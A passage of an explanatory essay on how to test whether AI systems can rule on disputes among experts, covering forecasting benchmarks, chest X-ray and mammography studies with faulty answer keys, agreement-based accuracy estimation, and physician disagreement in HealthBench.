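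Superforecasters still led in October 2025, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best AI model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* AI models had overtaken the typical member of the public, who fell from second place to 22nd within a year.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters. It also said that a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on market questions, which no AI had done before. In August the system had 76.6 points on these questions and the superforecasters had 75.6, on a scale where 100 is perfect and always saying 50% earns 50. The institute said the results suggest equality more than an AI lead.

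This comparison has little human data. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters made one set of forecasts, and only 57 of their market questions and 521 of their database questions have been resolved. The AI systems answered different, later questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty to compare the two. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

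The AI systems' skill may also come partly from market prices. On market questions, forecasters can see the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. In a pseudonymous analysis, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that anyone who submitted that price would get 70.93 points. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of entries, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench's own basic AI models got 51.5 points without the price and 68.1 with it, so nearly everything they achieved came from the market.

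An AI system that repeats the market price gives little new evidence to someone who can look up the price. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system only matched the market and cited market trackers to explain its forecasts.

### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison, because humans and AI systems answer the same questions at about the same time. In early 2026, 173 AI bots forecast events such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. Ten of Metaculus's best human forecasters ("Pros") answered 99 of the same questions, and the organisers hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots. The organisers then combined the Pros' forecasts into one team forecast and did the same for the ten best bots.

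On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability. If the bots gave 80% to the right answer and the Pros gave 90%, the bots would score about −12. Metaculus reports that the bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the previous comparison, from the second quarter of 2025, they averaged −20.03 on 93 questions.

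The gap then shrank again, though the change was small enough that it could be due to chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Individual Pros still took the top four places when Wilson ranked every person and bot separately.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours on it. But the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and a Cup has only about fifty questions, as Scott Alexander notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Contestants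 also earn more the longer their forecasts are close to the right answer, which may favour software that can update at any hour.

The comparisons with the Pros are better evidence than the Cup, and they show that AI and the Pros are nearly equal. Alexander's later essay *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" top humans on ordinary questions. There is good evidence that they equal top humans, but the claim that they beat them so far depends on the Cup and on ForecastBench's narrow ranking.

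### How long a record has to be

Luck can easily hide a small difference in skill. To compare two forecasters, a tester can take the difference between their Brier scores on each question and average the differences. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, which measures how much they vary from question to question. With n independent questions, the 95% interval extends about 1.96 × 0.15 ÷ √n on either side of the average. For an average lead of 0.02, the interval excludes zero once

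n = (1.96 × 0.15 ÷ 0.02)² ≈ 216

A lead half that size would need four times as many questions, or about 864.

Even with 216 questions, the test will fail to detect one forecaster's true advantage of 0.02 about half the time, because the measured lead will be smaller than that. About 441 questions would give the test an 80% chance of detecting it.

The questions also have to be independent. Six questions about the price of oil may all depend on one war. If 432 questions come in groups of six, and the differences within each group have a correlation of 0.2, they contain only as much information as 216 independent ones.

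The Metaculus interval from early 2026 implies that the score differences had a standard deviation of about 18 points. With that much variation, confirming a lead of 1.25 points would take roughly 800 questions, but the Pros answered 99.

### Questions whose answers already exist

Testing AI systems on old questions would be much quicker, but a system may have seen the answers in its training data or may find them while searching the web. In one such test, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) did slightly better than the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.108 against 0.111. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of its search results. If a leak cuts the score on a question from 0.11 to zero, leaks on only 3% of questions would explain the whole lead. That is plausible, because a single question can involve many searches.

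Telling the system to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend they did not know the answers.

Some researchers have instead tested AI on scientific results that it is unlikely to have seen. BrainBench, which Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues published in 2024, used recent abstracts from a neuroscience journal. The researchers paired each abstract with a version in which the result had been changed, and asked language models and human neuroscientists to pick the real one. The models were right 81.4% of the time on average, and the neuroscientists 63.4%. The team looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none. But the models might have noticed that a changed result fitted badly with the rest of the text, which is a different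 skill from predicting the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

Later work came closer to real prediction. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two ideas for improving AI systems would do better when researchers tried them. In language processing, it picked the winner 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for human experts. On unpublished ideas, whose results it could not have read, it was right 63.6% of the time. This is useful evidence because researchers disagree about which ideas will work, but it is modest, since the model was wrong more than a third of the time.

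Old scientific disputes may be an even better test, but only for an AI system that has read nothing written after the dispute ended. In the 1980s, for example, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers, while most specialists blamed stress and excess acid. Marshall and Warren were right and later won a Nobel Prize, but any current AI system already knows this. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls an AI with no knowledge of modern events the "dream experimental setup" for studying long-range forecasts, and the same setup would work for old disputes.

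The choice of disputes would also matter. People remember the ulcer story because the outsiders won. A test made up of famous disputes would contain too many such stories, and a system that always sided with the minority would do well on it. A fairer test would use every dispute from a set source, such as one year of a medical journal, including the many in which the majority was right. Researchers could also ask AI systems about disputes that experiments will soon settle and publish the systems' answers before the results are known. This would rule out leaks, but the researchers would have to wait to score the answers.

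### From a good record to a verdict nobody can check

Someone who wants an AI to rule on disputes that may never get an answer could argue as follows:

1. The system beats experts on questions that get answered.
2. Disputed questions resemble those questions in what makes an answer right.
3. The system applies the same ability where no answer will come.
4. So its verdict on disputed questions deserves more weight than the experts' opinions.

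AI systems so far roughly equal the best forecasters, but the evidence doesn't quite show that they beat experts. The best forecasters are mostly generalists, so a system that matches them on a question about an epidemic may still do worse than a virologist. The systems' average scores also include many questions on which there is little disagreement. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. A good average is therefore weak evidence of skill on the questions where experts disagree.

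A system that is only as accurate as two disagreeing experts could still help decide between them, but only if its errors are independent of theirs. They may not be if all three consulted the same market.

Only some disputed questions resemble answered ones. Whether a virus escaped from a laboratory is a question of fact, like whether a bank will fail by June, and it has a true answer even if nobody ever finds it. But a forecasting record gives no reason to trust the system on disputes about values, such as whether six more months of life are worth a painful operation.

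Even a dispute about facts can be much harder than the questions in a tournament. Tournament organisers choose questions that will have clear answers soon, and Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* criticises how many of these concern weather, sports and finance, where data is plentiful. Forecasters can start from how often similar things have happened, but someone investigating a unique event with missing records may have no such starting point.

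This makes it doubtful that the system would apply the same ability to questions that never get answered, although there is an argument that it would. AI is good at forecasting in large part because it can read an enormous amount. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes a bot that interpreted election results in Amharic for a single question. A system with this skill could also use it on an old archive, whether or not anyone ever confirms its conclusions.

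But AI forecasters have already had trouble with less familiar kinds of question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems from about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and the Riemann proof came in November. One such miss would prove little, since things with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, but a series of misses in the same direction suggests that a habit that works elsewhere, such as expecting slow change, fails when forecasting AI progress.

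Long-range questions have a similar problem. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) points out that forecasters get little feedback on them and may carry over habits that only suit short-range questions. When Alexander asked an AI forecaster whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040, it gave a 7% chance, with the caveat that the change might be impossible to measure because the country does not routinely track colds. That forecast can hardly be checked now, and may not be checkable in 2040 either.

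Researchers can test parts of this premise indirectly. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study questions about cause and effect. Nobody can rerun a real election to see what would have happened if the other party had won, but researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. This gives them an answer the forecaster could not have looked up, although skill in a game may not carry over to politics.

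A more direct test would be to pick disputed questions at random, ask the system for its verdicts, and then pay for the experiments or searches needed to answer the questions. Doing well on this sample would be good evidence that the system also does well on the disputes that weren't picked. The method can't cover disputes that no amount of money would settle, and these may include some of the most important ones.

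The weight a verdict deserves depends on how likely the system's ability is to carry over to the dispute. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time on questions that get answered. A layperson thinks there is a 60% chance that it is just as good on a certain kind of dispute, and a 40% chance that it does no better than a coin toss. Its verdict then has a 68% chance of being right (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5), or odds of about 2 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. That is still useful when the experts are evenly split. Testing the system on a thousand more questions about share prices would barely change the 60%, because the results would only make the layperson surer of the 80%.

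## Medical images: scoring a system against doctors who disagree

A radiologist who decides that a shadow on a chest X-ray is harmless may never learn whether it was, because doctors have no reason to biopsy a patient who seems well. Researchers therefore often score AI systems for medical images against a reference standard written by other doctors. If those doctors make mistakes, the systems' scores will be wrong too.

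### What a faulty answer key does to a score

A perfect system scores only 80% against an answer key that is right 80% of the time, but a panel can write a better key than one doctor. If three doctors are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right when all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), which totals 89.6% of the time. A perfect system would still be marked wrong on about one question in ten. With five doctors, the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

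A fair comparison between the system and human doctors needs doctors who did not help to write the answer key. A doctor on the three-person panel agrees with the majority unless both of her colleagues contradict her, which happens 16% of the time, so she scores 84%. An equally good doctor who had no vote scores only about 74%.

Errors in the key also hide differences in skill. If the key is right with probability k, and a system with accuracy a makes errors that are independent of the key's, the system's expected score is

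ak + (1 − a)(1 − k) = (1 − k) + (2k − 1)a

The measured gap between two systems is therefore the true gap multiplied by 2k − 1. When the key is right 80% of the time, a true lead of ten points looks like six. When it is right 60% of the time, the same lead looks like two points, and a tester would need roughly 25 times as many questions as with a perfect key to confirm it.

All this assumes that the system's errors are independent of the panel's. An AI trained on labels from similar doctors probably shares some of their mistakes, which inflates its score.

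### Chest X-rays that split the panel

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, measured how scores change with the certainty of the panel of radiologists who set the answer key. They used CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford Health Care. Five radiologists had independently examined 500 of them for nine findings, such as an enlarged heart, and the majority answer served as the key. The researchers compared four AI models from Google and OpenAI with three other radiologists who had read the same images but had no vote on the key, and sorted the images by how the panel had voted.

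The clearest results are for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The table gives the share of images on which each reader matched the panel's majority.

| Panel's vote | Images | Three other radiologists (average) | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 90% | 76% | 77% |
| 3 to 2 | 50 | 67% | 60% | 62% |

When the panel was unanimous, the radiologists beat the models by 26 points. When the panel split 3 to 2, the lead fell to 5 to 7 points. Across all nine findings, the radiologists' average accuracy fell from 95% on unanimous images to 63% on the most divided ones. The scores on divided images were also useless for comparing models. Gemini 3 did better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5, on the unanimous images but looked slightly worse on the divided ones.

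An overall score can hide this pattern. For enlarged hearts, the researchers used the F1 score, which combines the share of a reader's positive calls that are correct with the share of actual cases that the reader catches. Over all 500 X-rays, Gemini 3 scored 0.66 and the radiologists 0.68, so the model looked about as good as a specialist. On the 162 unanimous images, Gemini 3 scored 0.35 and the radiologists 0.70. But only about six of those images showed an enlarged heart, so a handful of X-rays produced most of that gap. The result for support devices is more reliable, because about 158 of the 345 unanimous images contained one.

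The researchers also analysed about 200,000 mammograms, but all the doctors' labels were used to make the answer key, so there was no independent doctor to compare with the AI. Instead, they simulated a human reader by picking at random from those labels. This reader was bound to score 100% wherever the doctors agreed, so the comparison is weak evidence of how AI and real doctors differ.

Elangovan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating an expert as a biased coin. If 60% of doctors would give the majority answer on a certain kind of image, a new doctor has a 60% chance of giving it. Her chance of giving the majority answer on at least 80 of 100 such images is about 1 in 60,000, however skilled she is. They recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement and giving most weight to the images on which the panel agreed.

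This is good advice for finding out whether a system can read X-rays. It is much less helpful for judging an adjudicator, because nobody needs one when five radiologists agree. Everyone scores badly on the divided images, perhaps because the images are too unclear for anyone to read well, or perhaps because the key is wrong so often that it hides real skill. If each panel member is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a three-to-two majority is no more reliable than a single radiologist. The key is then only 80% accurate on images with that split, and a system that read every one correctly would still score 80%.

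Doctors can improve an answer key by discussing the images as well as voting. In 2018 Jonathan Krause and colleagues at Google tried this with retinal photographs used to look for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. Three retina specialists graded the photographs separately, then discussed their disagreements until they settled on a grade. When the final grade differed from the majority's, a common reason was that graders had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel.

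Elangovan and colleagues would treat an adjudicator's label as just another expert opinion, since a different adjudicator might have decided otherwise. That seems about right for borderline cases, where a group may go along with its most confident member, but too harsh for a missed microaneurysm, which a specialist can usually see once a colleague points it out.

### Working out accuracy without a key

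If judges' errors are independent, it is possible to estimate how good they are without knowing any of the right answers. Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies a₁ and a₂. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate g is

g = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

2g − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

If a judge's accuracy is a, then 2a − 1 measures the judge's skill, from 0 for someone who guesses to 1 for someone who is always right. Two judges give one equation with two unknowns, so nobody can tell who is better. Adding a third judge makes three pairs and therefore three equations, which is enough to solve for all three accuracies.

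For example, suppose two doctors agree on 68% of scans, and an AI system agrees with each of them on 74%. The system agrees with both doctors equally often, so they must be equally accurate. The product of their skills is 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36, so each has a skill of 0.6 and an accuracy of 80%. The system's skill times 0.6 is 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48, so its skill is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. The same agreement rates would also fit two doctors who are right 20% of the time and a system that is right 10% of the time, so the method has to assume that the judges do better than guessing.

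We can use these estimates to decide when to follow the system. If the doctors disagree with each other, their opinions cancel, and the system's answer has a 90% chance of being right. Although the system is more accurate than either doctor alone, if both disagree with it, the odds are 16 to 9 that the doctors are right, assuming the two answers were equally likely to begin with.

In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a more general method, which gives each judge a separate rate for each kind of mistake. This matters in medicine, where missing a tenth of all cancers is very different from suspecting cancer in a tenth of healthy patients. A typical version provisionally treats the majority's answers as correct and uses them to estimate each judge's error rates. It then calculates how probable each answer is, giving more weight to judges who seem reliable, and repeats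 the two steps until the estimates stabilize. The standard method still assumes that judges' errors are independent given the true answer.

### When judges share a mistake

Suppose both doctors and the AI system learned from the same textbook, and an error in it makes all three wrong on 20% of cases. On the other 80%, each doctor is right 80% of the time, the system is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. The doctors now agree on 74.4% of all cases, and the system agrees with each of them on 81.6%. The formula estimates accuracy at about 85% for the doctors and 95% for the system, but the true figures are 64% and 76%.

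The estimates are too high because every shared mistake counts as an agreement, and more agreement raises the estimate. A tester could not detect this from the agreement rates.

This error would not make the system a worse adjudicator. All three judges agree on every case that the textbook gets wrong, so the doctors disagree only about other cases, where the system is right 95% of the time. The shared error still harms patients, but only in cases where nobody would have asked for a ruling.

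An error the system shares with only one of the doctors is more dangerous. Suppose Doctor A and the system both learned from the faulty textbook, while Doctor B trained elsewhere and is right 80% of the time on every kind of case. Everything else stays the same.

| Judge | True accuracy | Accuracy according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 64% | 79% |
| Doctor B | 80% | 64% |
| AI system | 76% | 104% |

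Doctor B is the most accurate of the three but gets the lowest estimate, because she often disagrees with two judges who share a mistake. When the doctors disagree, the system is right only 58% of the time. The impossible figure of 104% at least shows that an assumption is wrong. If the textbook error affected only 5% of cases, the formula would give the system a believable 97%, when its true accuracy is 90%.

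Judges who learned from different textbooks can still make the same mistakes, because some images are harder than others. If every CheXpert image were equally hard and the radiologists' errors were independent, radiologists who matched a unanimous panel 95% of the time would match a 3-to-2 majority about 90% of the time. The actual figure was 63%. Uneven difficulty also makes the formula overestimate accuracy. Two doctors who are always right on an easy half of the images and right 60% of the time on a hard half have a true accuracy of 80%, but the formula gives 86%.

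Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, avoids assuming independence by using logic alone to work out what the judges' answers rule out. Suppose a doctor looks at ten scans and calls four cancer and six clear. Before anyone sees her answers, there are 286 possible combinations of how many scans really show cancer, how many of those she gets right and how many of the clear ones she gets right. Her answers reduce these to 35, which still include the possibilities that she is right about every scan and that she is wrong about every scan.

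If two doctors disagree on 32 of 100 yes-or-no questions, one of them is wrong each time. Together they have made at least 32 mistakes in 200 answers, so their average accuracy is at most 84%. This limit holds whatever textbooks they used. There is no useful lower limit, because both could also be wrong on every question where they agree. If they agree on all 100 questions, their accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

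Corrada-Emmanuel uses reasoning of this kind to build an alarm for AI systems that grade other AI systems. In one example, GPT-4 and a group of researchers each compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing the better one or declaring a tie. From the totals alone, he could show that at least one of the two graders was right less than about 46% of the time on at least one of the three verdicts. Measured later against an answer key based on human experts' judgements, GPT-4's accuracy on ties was about 14%, so the alarm was correct but greatly understated the problem.

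Counting how often judges agree can prove that a judge is unreliable, but to prove that one is reliable, testers need evidence that does not come from the judges.

### Breast screening, where some mistakes come to light

In breast screening, some of this evidence arrives later. Radiologists may call a woman's mammogram (a breast X-ray) clear, and a year later she finds a lump that turns out to be cancer. Doctors call this an interval cancer because it appears between screenings.

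An interval cancer is not always a radiologist's mistake. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites reviews in which about 20–30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the earlier mammogram. Others may have been invisible then or may not have existed yet. But a screening method that misses more cancers should lead to more interval cancers, so researchers can compare two methods by counting them.

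The MASAI trial did this in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its organisers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or to screening with AI. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. The second could see the first's assessment, as is normal in the region, so their opinions were not independent and their agreement rate can't be used in the formula above.

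In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up about 7%. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were supposed to look at the unmarked image first. They were told to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

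*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the screenings found. The interval cancers could be counted only after every woman had completed two years of follow-up. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) reported them in January 2026.

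| | Screening with AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group but found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in cancers found is 9% to 51%, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

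The risk scores were good at separating women who needed a close look from those who did not. In their analysis of the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues found that the 490 mammograms with the highest scores contained 136 of the AI group's 244 detected cancers. The 30,464 mammograms with scores from 1 to 7 contained six, or about one per 5,000 mammograms.

The result for interval cancers is less clear. The AI group had 12% fewer per 1,000 women, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The organisers had decided in advance to accept the AI method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, which they narrowly did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", which fairly describes the count (82 against 93), but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

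Plain accuracy would be a poor measure here because few of the women screened have breast cancer. A reader who called every mammogram in the standard group clear would have been right more than 99% of the time. Researchers therefore report sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, and specificity, the share of women without cancer it correctly clears. Gommers and colleagues give a specificity of 98.5% for both groups. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420 cancers), compared with 73.8% without it.

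Most of that rise in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Even with 93 interval cancers, like the standard group, the AI group would have had a sensitivity of 78.4%. This is a problem because the calculation counts a cancer that would never have harmed anyone the same as a deadly one.

The results also may not hold elsewhere, because all the readings took place at one centre, with one brand of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. The trial tested radiologists working with AI, so it does not show what would happen if the AI made the decisions. The radiologists often overruled the AI, recalling only 39% of the women with the highest scores.

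### What later cancers cannot settle

Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 or so might have shown up at the next screening or later, in which case the AI helped doctors find them early. Some might never have caused symptoms before the woman died of something else. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery and other treatment the woman did not need.

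The AI group had 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, and the standard group had 45. Low-grade in situ cancers are the most likely to stay harmless, and reassuringly, each group had three of the main type, which forms in the milk ducts. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, usually the slowest-growing grade. Hernström and colleagues conclude that AI contributes to the early detection of "clinically relevant" cancer. Many of the extra cancers probably were clinically relevant, but the trial can't show how many.

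Following individual patients doesn't solve the problem, because once doctors have removed a tumour, nobody can see what it would have done if left alone. Researchers can estimate overdiagnosis only by comparing large groups over many years, and they disagree about how to do it.

The disagreement is largely about timing. Suppose doctors in a town without screening diagnose 100 breast cancers a year, and a new screening programme finds every cancer two years early. In its first year the programme finds 300 cancers, including 200 that would have been diagnosed over the following two years. After that it finds 100 a year, as before. Researchers who compared the town with an unscreened one would count 200 extra cancers and might call them overdiagnosis, although all of them would have been diagnosed later without screening. If screening stopped, the town would have almost no new diagnoses for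 two years and the surplus would disappear.

In September 2026 Sisse Helle Njor of the University of Southern Denmark and her colleagues argued that this sort of mistake had produced the high estimates of overdiagnosis. Earlier estimates were as high as 30–50% of the cancers that screening finds. The new study's figure is below 5%, according to HealthDay's *Less Overdiagnosis In Breast Cancer Screening Than Thought, Study Finds* (2026). The team compared each of the eight randomised trials of mammography with Danish screening records at matching points in time. Some Danish regions began screening 17 years before others, so the records show what happens over a long period.

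SciTechDaily's *Scientists Reassess a Major Risk of Breast Cancer Screening* explains that the extra cancers in the trials closely matched what the Danish records would predict. That conclusion depends on the 5% figure, which is an estimate for the Danish programme. The argument about timing is a convincing reason to distrust the highest figures, but it is less convincing as proof of the new one. Older trials also cannot show whether AI finds a different mix of cancers than the radiologists in those trials did.

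MASAI's organisers could learn more from later screenings. If the AI mostly found cancers early, the women in its group should have fewer cancers in the following years, but if it mostly found harmless ones, there should be little or no drop. This would only work if the two groups' later screenings were comparable, and many Swedish regions have already started using AI for everyone.

A larger trial is starting in England, with nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years. It will test whether AI would allow one specialist to review most mammograms instead of two, according to HeadTopics' *England launches world's largest AI breast cancer screening trial with 700,000 women*. Like MASAI, it mainly tests AI as an assistant.

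To test AI as an adjudicator, researchers could collect mammograms that two radiologists had read independently and disagreed about. They would compare the AI's ruling on each one with biopsy results and any cancers that appeared over the next few years. They would also need to follow the women who were not recalled, because a test limited to women with biopsies would leave out most of the cancers that a radiologist had wrongly dismissed. The English trial is large enough to contain many such disagreements and could supply the images if its organisers record each reader's independent opinion.

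## Medical advice: when doctors disagree about what a good answer is

No test can show whether a chatbot gave good advice to a parent who asked about a child's fever, the way a biopsy can show whether a shadow on a mammogram was cancer. The advice has to be accurate, but the chatbot may also need to ask for missing details, mention dangers without causing panic, and keep the answer short enough for a worried parent to read. Doctors who agree on the medicine can still disagree about whether an answer is good, because they disagree about how much each of these things matters.

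### How HealthBench turns an answer into a score

The usual way to grade open-ended answers is to have doctors list what a good one should contain and then check each answer against the list. OpenAI did this in 2025 with HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations about health. According to *Introducing HealthBench*, a post on OpenAI's forum, 262 physicians across 60 countries helped build it.

Each conversation ends with a message that the AI system has to answer. Physicians wrote criteria for a good answer and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that there are about 48,000 criteria in total.

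Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a fever. The physicians might give 10 points for telling the parent to get medical help immediately, 5 points for asking how well the baby is feeding, and −8 points for suggesting aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. An answer that urges immediate help but also suggests aspirin earns 10 − 8 = 2 points. *TheraAgent* (2026), a paper on AI treatment planning, explains that the score is the points earned divided by the most an answer could earn. The maximum here is 15, so this answer scores 2/15, or 13%.

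OpenAI uses its model GPT-4.1 to determine which criteria an answer meets. OpenAI had physicians judge some of the same answers, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. This makes it a reasonable substitute for a physician as a grader, although the physicians may be wrong.

The Decoder also describes how OpenAI compared its models with doctors. In September 2024, physicians who wrote answers without AI scored lower than the models, but physicians could still improve the models' answers by editing them. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored those written by physicians.

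A checklist can exaggerate this kind of lead. A doctor might tell the parent of the feverish baby only to go to hospital at once. That answer earns 10 of the 15 points, while a longer one that also asks about feeding earns all 15, even though the parent may be better off with the short answer.

HealthBench Professional, a newer test released in April 2026, adjusts scores for length. It has 525 conversations in which clinicians ask an AI for help with their work. Physicians scored 43.7 out of 100, even with unlimited time and internet access, according to Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians. About a third of the conversations came from physicians trying to expose the models' weaknesses, which should have made the test harder for AI than for doctors. But OpenAI built the test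 and ran it on its own models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* questions how much of the 11-point gain comes from the clinical product rather than the way the benchmark works.

By November 2026 the original HealthBench was no longer much use for comparing new systems. *InclusionMed* (2026), a review of medical AI tests, dropped it because eight models of very different strength got similar scores, with a standard deviation of at most 4 points. On HealthBench Professional, which the review kept, its ten highest-ranked models did best at communicating with patients (median score 69.1) and much worse on safety and ethics (median 48.8). Safety and ethics scores ranged from 21.0 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 62.5 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The grader, GPT-5.4, was also an OpenAI model, so it could have favoured OpenAI's systems. Having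 another company's model grade the same answers would be an easy way to check.

### Where physicians' disagreement comes from

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines why physicians disagree, using the judgements that OpenAI collected to check its grader. In 60,896 judgements, 186 physicians said whether an answer met a particular criterion. Most cases were judged by two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. They said yes 77% of the time. Two people who said yes that often at random would disagree on about 35% of cases, so the physicians agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin.

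Borgohain and Mariathas used a statistical model to find where the variation in the yes-or-no judgements came from. Only 2.4% came from some physicians being stricter than others, and 15.8% from some criteria being harder to meet. The model did not explain the other 81.8%.

The unexplained 81.8% of the variation includes both disagreement between physicians and differences between the answers they judged, because the model had no separate term for the answer. Physicians may agree, for example, that one answer meets a criterion and another does not. A rough calculation from the published figures separates the two. If one physician says yes (1) and the other says no (0), the variance of their two judgements is 0.5. This happened in 22.5% of cases, so the average variance within a case is about 0.11, compared with a total variance of 0.18. Around 60% of the variation therefore comes from physicians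 disagreeing about the same case. Since differences in strictness account for only 2.4%, nearly all of this disagreement depends on the case.

The researchers then tested what might predict disagreement, and most of the factors they tried did not predict it well. The choice of criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. No two medical specialties differed reliably. Leaving out the votes of seven unusual physicians changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

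Missing information made a clear difference. Physicians had separately labelled some of the conversations according to whether anything in them was uncertain, and why.

| Type of conversation | Cases | Share on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| The medicine itself is uncertain | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing details or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Medical uncertainty made no difference, perhaps because physicians who don't know which treatment is best can still agree that an answer should admit this. Missing details are harder to deal with. If a user writes only "my chest hurts", one physician may picture a 25-year-old who has been lifting weights, and another a 60-year-old smoker.

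Filling in the details might therefore reduce disagreement, but nobody has tested this by adding them and asking the physicians again. The labels also explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. AI systems have trouble with missing details too. Seven of the ten top models in *InclusionMed* met the criteria about gathering and clarifying information less often than any other kind.

Some of the remaining disagreement may be random, but HealthBench can't show how much, because no physician judged the same case twice. In a study of breast biopsies cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists who looked again at borderline samples repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

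### Three psychiatrists rate the same replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found even less agreement about mental health advice. They asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. The replies came from four models, and the psychiatrists did not know which model wrote each one. After a 90-minute session to practise and discuss the scales, each psychiatrist rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. These included correctness, empathy, possible harm and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the reply stated the limits of AI.

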